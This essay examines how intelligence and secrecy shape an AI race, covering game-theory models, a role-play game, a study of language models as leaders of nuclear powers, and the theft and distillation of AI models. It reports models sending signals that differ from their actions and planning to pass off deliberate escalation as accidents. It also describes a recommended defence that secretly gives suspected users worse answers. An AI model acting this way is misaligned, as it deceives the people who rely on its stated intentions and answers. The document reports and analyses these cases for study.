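In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war. War is destructive, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth an average of 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10), so both would prefer any deal that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 to war.

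One of Fearon's explanations for war is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In a simple example, A and B are dividing something worth 100, and B does not know how strong A is. A strong A has a 60% chance of winning a war and will accept an offer of 50, while a weak A has a 30% chance and will accept 20. If B offers 50, it is sure of peace and keeps 50. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when A is weak but gets a war, worth 30 to B, when A is strong. If B thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 55 on average, so B chooses it. Half the time this leads to a war, although a deal giving A 55 would have left both sides better off than fighting.

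A strong A cannot solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get 50 instead of 20. Demonstrating its strength could destroy the advantage. For example, a secret way into B's computer networks stops working once B knows about it. If B had a reliable spy, it would offer a strong A 50 and a weak A 20, which would prevent the war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews earlier formal models, which suggest that states whose rivals think them weak tend to arm in private. States may also keep their capabilities secret to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

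Fearon's other main explanation is that states cannot always commit to a bargain. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but everyone knows that B will have superintelligence next year and would then win a war 95% of the time. War would then be worth 85 to B, so B would leave A no more than 15. A war today is worth 40 to A. B can promise to be generous, but nothing will force it to keep that promise next year, so A has reason to attack now.

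*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to the race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. If that is right, good intelligence will not always prevent war. A spy who correctly reports that B is a year from success gives A a motive to attack and a deadline. In a model by Bas and Coe that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, preventive war depends more on how soon a strong state expects its rival to finish a weapon than on whether the rival is working on one.

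Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that because AI is so hard to measure, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. The spying would then have created the private information that makes war more likely.

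### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Fearon's states bargain over something that already exists. A race to build a new technology adds the danger that the winner will build it carelessly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that it can grow when the competitors know more about each other.

Each of n teams has a capability x, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

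A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can gain more by dropping its precautions than by being good at building AI.

When two teams have maximum enmity (e = 1), μ = 2, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains εs/2. It would have won half the time anyway, and the extra ε risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Since s cannot exceed 1, the gain is never larger than the loss. For n teams, the general formula for safety is μ/(en),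 up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is x/2. Weak teams skimp on safety because they will probably lose otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The winner's capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

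When both capabilities are known, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage, Δ, and the enmity between the rivals, e. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so the leader is secure only if s is no higher than Δ/e. With maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals Δ, and the average risk of disaster is 42%.

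Three pairs of teams show what knowledge changes in this example:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

A team that learns it is far ahead can keep its precautions, but one that learns a rival is close behind has to abandon most of them, even if it is very capable. In this example, knowledge does more harm than good on average because the teams' capabilities are less than 1 apart three-quarters of the time, which forces the leader to give up some safety.

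The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Sharing information makes the race safer in the fourth row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little. As skill becomes more important, secrecy becomes the safer option. The risk when capabilities are private is that a weak team wins, which can happen only if all the others are weak too. Public capabilities make the race dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often.

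More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 60% if nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases, so ignorance reduces it only slightly. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust or merging projects. They also note that keeping information secret can make it harder to build trust.

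The model does not include spies, but it can be used to show how theft might harm others besides the victim. Suppose a follower steals enough to shrink a rival's lead from 0.8 to 0.2, and both sides know it. With maximum enmity, the leader's safety falls from 80% to 20%. The follower might still lose the race, but everyone would face a much greater risk.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that teams cannot lie about their capabilities and that the best score always wins. The safest case also requires teams to know nothing about their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this by saying that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That described AI better in 2013 than it does today, when developers test their own models constantly.

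### When a small lead does not settle the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the state with the higher performance always wins. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)], where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches the certainty assumed in the older model.

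Disclosing capabilities makes a race safer when luck plays a large part in who wins, because a state that finds its rival close behind gains little by cutting corners, and both sides remain careful. Disclosure can make the race more dangerous when a tiny lead settles it, because the same discovery makes both sides reckless. Secrecy carries a different danger, since a state that knows it is weak may gamble without knowing how strong its rival is. As luck becomes more important, this danger falls more slowly than the danger under disclosure.

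In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m passes 6. Even then, the difference may be small. When the better performer is certain to win, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of just under 50% with either kind. The case for secrecy in a decisive race is stronger when skill matters more.

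In another version of the model, the loser's safety matters too, because both sides carry out dangerous tests. Each side takes fewer precautions in this version, since part of the benefit goes to its rival. Each may choose only half as much safety as in the earlier version if both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities.

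A race may become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 British and American officials had a much clearer idea and spent heavily to finish first. If AI follows the same pattern, comparing capabilities openly would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end. Even then, a state that learned it was hopelessly behind might stop racing.

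The historical cases are weaker evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as a case in which capabilities were private and the gap was large. Americans thought they were behind, so they took risks to catch up. But the United States was ahead, and Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged the mistake. States in the model may be uncertain about a rival, but the rival cannot deceive them. The model therefore helps explain why a state that thinks it is behind would hurry, but not how a bluff could convince a leading state that it is behind.

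### News that arrives late

Governments and companies usually learn what their rivals are doing after a delay. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Developing the technology further risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone, and they can keep earning from what they have built.

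If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends, because a firm that stops at the right point knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If they see it only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and it still faces the risk of disaster.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firms discount future profits by 10% a year and the technology is extremely dangerous. Continuous racing would bring disaster within a year about 63% of the time. If both firms stopped immediately, each would have a future worth ten times its current annual profit, compared with only 1.2 times if they raced forever. If news of one firm's actions takes a year on average to reach the other, stopping first is worth 4.7 times current annual profit. The firms can get stuck in an endless race only if that news takes more than 15 years on average.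 Few secrets last that long, so delay alone would not keep this race going.

Distrust makes the problem much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about a one-in-twelve chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms may still manage to stop together at an agreed time, because checking would take so long that each might as well keep its side of the bargain. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm does better to keep racing while it waits for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. It makes sense to stop first and expect a sensible rival to follow only when news takes less than about seven months.

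Improving intelligence can therefore undermine restraint at first, though further improvement can make restraint possible again. In this example, cutting the time each side needs to check on the other from three years to one would make matters worse, but cutting it to three months would help.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible only when AI capabilities get ahead of it, so firms can avoid the danger by matching that pace. But each firm sees its rival's new models only when they are deployed, so a firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before the other responds.

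An invented example shows why it matters how long a firm can hide its models. Suppose a year of development at full speed increases a firm's profits at a rate of 30% and reduces its rival's at a rate of 25%. Safety research advances half as fast as development can, and the firms discount the future by 10% a year. If AI gets ahead of safety, the chance of disaster is about 5% a year. Keeping pace with safety is then worth 13.3 times current annual profit. Cheating is worth 11.3 times current annual profit if a firm can hide its models for one year, and 15.3 times if it can hide them for four. Firms therefore do better by cheating once they can hide their models for more than about 2.6 years.

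With the other numbers unchanged, firms could not sustain restraint if the annual risk were below 2.5%, even with complete openness, because they would gain too much by racing. Above 15%, they could sustain restraint however long the delay. Between those levels, firms might benefit from letting outside evaluators inspect their unreleased models, since this would shorten the delay.

The effect of learning about a rival depends on what is learned. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, players learn how capable their rivals are, and discovering that the race is close can make them reckless. In the models of delayed observation, players learn whether a rival has slowed down, which a firm often needs to know before it can safely slow down itself. A spy inside a laboratory is likely to report both kinds of information.

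### Theft and broken promises in AI role-play

The players in these models do not choose to steal or deceive, but people playing similar games often do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Participants represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Three senior facilitators, who had run almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024, told an interviewer what they remembered.

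The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so a thief who copies them can run the model. Players also widely used cyberattacks, especially for spying. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it a low priority internally. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other.

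Several teams in the game often reached transformative AI at the same time, perhaps partly because of theft. That made a single winner less likely, but races still often split the players into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing bloc would use military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical. Such an agreement would directly address the fear of permanent domination, but the winner might later break its word, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

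We cannot infer from these results how often real laboratories would steal from each other. They are the facilitators' impressions of a game designed to resemble a race and to raise awareness of AI's dangers. Players may have turned to espionage because they thought the game called for it, and they did not risk prison or a trade war by stealing a model in the game. The sessions do show that people in these roles readily think of theft and deception, and that agreements in the game did not make them stop.

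### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced human players with three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models acted as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models' developers have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

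On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the actions, but he scored the actions for his analysis. Scores began at 125 points for nuclear threats and posturing, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 850 for threats of strategic attack. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

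The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident, while the opponent just saw an escalation. The models' memory of earlier turns faded with time, except for serious betrayals, which stayed clear.

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched theirs in 72% to 75% of cases and Gemini in only half. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes:

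| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 points | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 points | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 points | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Anyone who judged Claude by its record in minor matters would have trusted it too much when nuclear weapons were involved. Its opponents could see this pattern in their memories but did not adjust to it. Payne calls it a deliberate strategy of building trust. The figures alone cannot establish that it was deliberate, because a model that became more aggressive as a crisis worsened might produce the same pattern.

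GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents escalated without much fear. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. In games with deadlines it became far more aggressive, with its typical peak of escalation rising from 175 points to 900, and it won six of eight.

In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 announced an action worth 350 points on turn 18 but chose one worth 80. Because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier, Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign worth 725 points and this time chose what it had announced. An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

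A deadline may have acted like the fear of permanent defeat, since a losing model had no later chance to recover. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

### Good predictions and costly surprises

The models were fairly good at predicting each other in open-ended games. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, while over the whole tournament Gemini tended to expect too much aggression. Errors were larger when a model underestimated its opponent, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini.

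These averages don't show the mistakes that mattered most. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, and then predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Both losers noticed the danger but gave it too little weight in their forecasts. Similarly, analysts before 1949 noticed the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld but didn't change their estimate of the Soviet bomb.

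At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. A side that escalates by mistake faces a version of Fearon's problem, because an aggressor could also claim that its attack was an accident. In several passages Payne quotes, the models tried to exploit this confusion. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, since its opponent would see both as parts of one plan. Gemini planned to use an accident to appear more reckless than it was. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen very aggressive actions that stopped short of all-out war. Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

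Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and 18% of the time once a side had used tactical weapons or gone further. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would carry out their threats.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. His reasoning is that a player who trusts its forecast of the opponent can escalate with confidence, whereas doubt might have made it hesitate. The evidence comes from the three games in which each model played against itself:

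| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear turn | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

This does not establish the general claim. The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first, and one of the pairs with high credibility played for 40 turns. Each pairing also involved a different model, so credibility may have had nothing to do with the pace. GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games better support a narrower conclusion, that what a player is known for matters as much as how firmly that reputation is held, and that a firm reputation for restraint may invite attack.

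### How far simulated leaders resemble real ones

A language model can explain its strategy convincingly without keeping track of the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Are More Diverse* with a simplified AI race. Each round, a company chooses safe development, which advances it by 1, or unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5 and earns more immediately. The leader at the end wins a prize of 100, but its unsafe choices may cause a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

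Over nine rounds against a safe rival, a company that always chose unsafe development would earn 121.6 if it avoided a setback. On average, it would earn about 109 if the maximum risk of a setback were 10%, but only 12 if it were 90%. Two companies that always played safe would earn 59 each. A player therefore needs to track the risk as well as the score to do well.

Pham and colleagues found that models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the game or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or just changing the format of their answers, could change their later choices. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could also respond very differently to an opponent. Fluent strategic reasoning is therefore weak evidence that Payne's models understood their crisis, although these findings do not prove that they misunderstood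 it.

Language models may also be more warlike than people. Payne cites a study in which Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

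Payne's models never made a concession, which may be their largest difference from real leaders. Eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island. They had advisers who disagreed with them, private ways of contacting each other and several days to change their minds. They could also die in the war they were trying to avoid, whereas a simulation can only describe that danger to its players.

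Payne's games all begin with a confrontation already under way, and *Intelligence Rising* begins with a race, so neither can show how often real leaders would keep a rivalry from reaching that point.

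## Theft of AI secrets and the defences against it

Players of *Intelligence Rising* often stole model weights and algorithmic secrets from each other. The best-documented cases from real AI companies are more modest. An engineer copied the designs of Google's AI supercomputers, and Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers from American models through fake accounts. It is much harder to find out whether any government has stolen the weights of a leading model, because a competent thief would leave few traces and keep quiet.

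### What a thief can take

A thief who has a model's weights and enough chips to run it may still be unable to build the next model, because the weights do not show how the developer made them. Stolen training methods can improve every later model, and employees who change jobs can carry them in their heads. A model's output is the easiest thing to take. A competitor can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A rival can learn from stolen plans how far behind it is, although the plans do not improve any model.

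An invented example shows how much of a lead each theft might remove. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a United Nations report cited in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. Suppose a leader has the same fivefold advantage in chips, and its methods also get three times as much out of each chip. In effect it has fifteen times the follower's computing power. If this effective power grows tenfold a year on both sides, the follower is about 14 months behind. (The gap in years is the base-10 logarithm of the advantage.)

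| What the follower steals | Who could take it | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 14 months |
| Plans | Insiders, eavesdroppers | 14 months, but the follower knows it |
| Outputs | Any competitor that can get accounts | Smaller in the skills it copies |
| Methods | Employees who change jobs, hackers | About 8 months |
| Weights | State hackers, insiders | None at first, then growing back to 14 months |

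The gap grows back after a theft of weights because the leader keeps working. If the follower can only run the stolen model, it is six months behind the leader six months after the theft. After 14 months, its own research has caught up with the stolen model, and it is no further ahead than it would have been without the theft. To keep the benefit, it must steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research. A single theft therefore helps the follower more as AI gets better at AI research.

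### The engineer who copied Google's designs

The strongest evidence of theft comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In that time he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, Zhisuan.

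In a November 2023 document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan wrote that it just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him seem to be at the office. One helper was thus enough to fake a record that looks like one of Jervis's indices.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the espionage charges required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. The prosecution had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai,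 but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads. Even by then, the judge wrote, the evidence suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He added that prosecutors had not tied any of Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state at trial.

In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a brazen theft. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal on the espionage counts.

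In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, including MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that the department said had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, as the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

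Ding's theft probably did little to close the gap between the two countries. His company would still have had to obtain thousands of advanced chips and make them work together, much as the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it had a bomb design.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation seems to have happened on a far larger scale, though the evidence comes from the companies and governments that object to it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's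 network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

The accounts averaged around 700 exchanges each, so few would have stood out on volume alone. Their coordination exposed them. Hundreds of accounts would send tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and kept to a coordinated schedule. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

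Anthropic says it has high confidence in naming the three companies. It matched internet addresses and details of the requests to them, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. But it published only totals and a description of its methods, not the records. Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusation, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that the limits have failed.

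In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) endorsed the accusation and widened it. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies, and OpenAI, Google and xAI models to those copied. The agencies say that distillation significantly shortened the Chinese companies' development times and was the core of their work rather than a supplement. They think the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

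The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied to train its R1 and V3 models, but both came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they cannot explain why the original was so good or so cheap. DeepSeek also accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. It may have taken much more from other companies' models, but the published figures for Claude are stronger evidence that copying was central for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

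China has replied that distillation is common practice in the AI industry, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The technique is common, and Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. But China's reply does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. *Fortune* (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard practice begins in its coverage of Anthropic's accusations. Anthropic says the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is a different wrong from stealing files.

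A company that distils coding skills from one model and mathematical skills from another, then does further training of its own, could build a model that is better than each of them at something. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was therefore too reassuring when he compared distillation to copying someone's homework and said that the copier can never get a higher mark.

### Defending a model by giving worse answers

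The agencies advise AI companies to respond to suspected distillation with deception of their own, subtly altering their models' answers so that the copied material is worth less. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a company can, for example, limit how deeply its model reasons, make the model's style inconsistent or switch the suspected user to a weaker model without saying so.

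The copiers already have a countermeasure, since according to the advisory they run sophisticated checks on the quality of the answers they receive. Honest customers may have no such checks. Constant activity on an account is one warning sign of distillation, but a legitimate business that has automated some of its work also uses its account day and night. If the company wrongly suspects that business, it may give the business worse answers for months without either noticing the mistake. Customers who know about the policy also have reason to doubt sound answers.

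### A hidden recorder and a series of hacks

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. The US attorney general described an attempt to steal sensitive communications from the company, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

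He is charged with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the defence denies he has any special or covert ties to that government.

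Prosecutors also told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. The judge who granted bail said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that the engineer's computer did contain trade-secret material. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, and until then the case is poor evidence that foreign governments are spying on AI companies.

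In December 2026, the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into the systems of several US agencies. This was suspected state hacking, but not of AI companies. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes Beijing's denial. Artex automates the stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to removing data. The FBI had warned in November that some intruders using it gained privileged access in under three hours.

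Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, and that the FBI's warning did not attribute the agency breaches to China. The use of Artex does not identify the hackers either, because it is open-source software.

### RAND's five levels of security

AI companies often measure their defences against a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. Each level is the amount of protection that would probably stop a certain kind of attacker.

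| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

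On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reached level 3. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). The exact rating is uncertain, but there is little doubt that both companies are vulnerable to a determined state.

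A level 4 theft would cost about $10 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to be worth more than $1 trillion when they go public. Tools like Artex add to the risk. If ten people with AI can do what once took a hundred, a laboratory becomes easier to rob even though its defences have not changed.

Better security slows a developer down. Rosen said that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that, to improve its security, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for using its development computers.

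Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. If a theft of weights would wipe out that lead, and the company cared only about staying ahead of the thief, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by more than about 23 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. The company's competitors at home also gain six weeks on it, whether or not anyone tries to steal its model. Only the company is set back by the delay, while every American developer benefits if the model stays out of China. This is a good argument for the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, that the government should require AI companies to do much more.

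### Suspicion of foreign staff

A company with excellent defences against hackers still has to trust its employees. Another Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, describes how OpenAI trains its staff to guard against spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy. The company also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe their whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are spying for someone else. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

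Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he was 90% certain Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the remarks irresponsible. Coxon had worked on training models, not on security, and he offered no evidence for the figure in the published extracts, so his claim is best treated as one insider's opinion.

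He could be right, but that wouldn't help anyone find a spy. Suppose one employee in a thousand secretly works for a foreign government. A company with 2,300 employees would have about a 90% chance of employing at least one. A vetting procedure that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of loyal staff would flag about 115 loyal employees and two spies there.

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry, and some Trump administration officials regard Chinese employees as a security weakness. Restrictions on Chinese staff would deprive American labs of many of their best researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States came from China, slightly more than the 37% who were American. Such restrictions would also miss spies of other nationalities. Theodore Hall and David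 Greenglass, who spied at Los Alamos, were both born in New York. Limiting the number of people who can copy the weights protects against thieves from any country.

People who expect unfair suspicion may leave or never come. In 2023 a federal judge in Boston sentenced a Chinese-born American engineer to six months in prison for possessing a stolen chip design, after a jury had acquitted him of every other charge it considered. The judge declined to dismiss the case, although he agreed that there had been implicit bias in it and said it was hard to say that the man's race or ethnicity had played no part, according to The Lexington Observer's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023).

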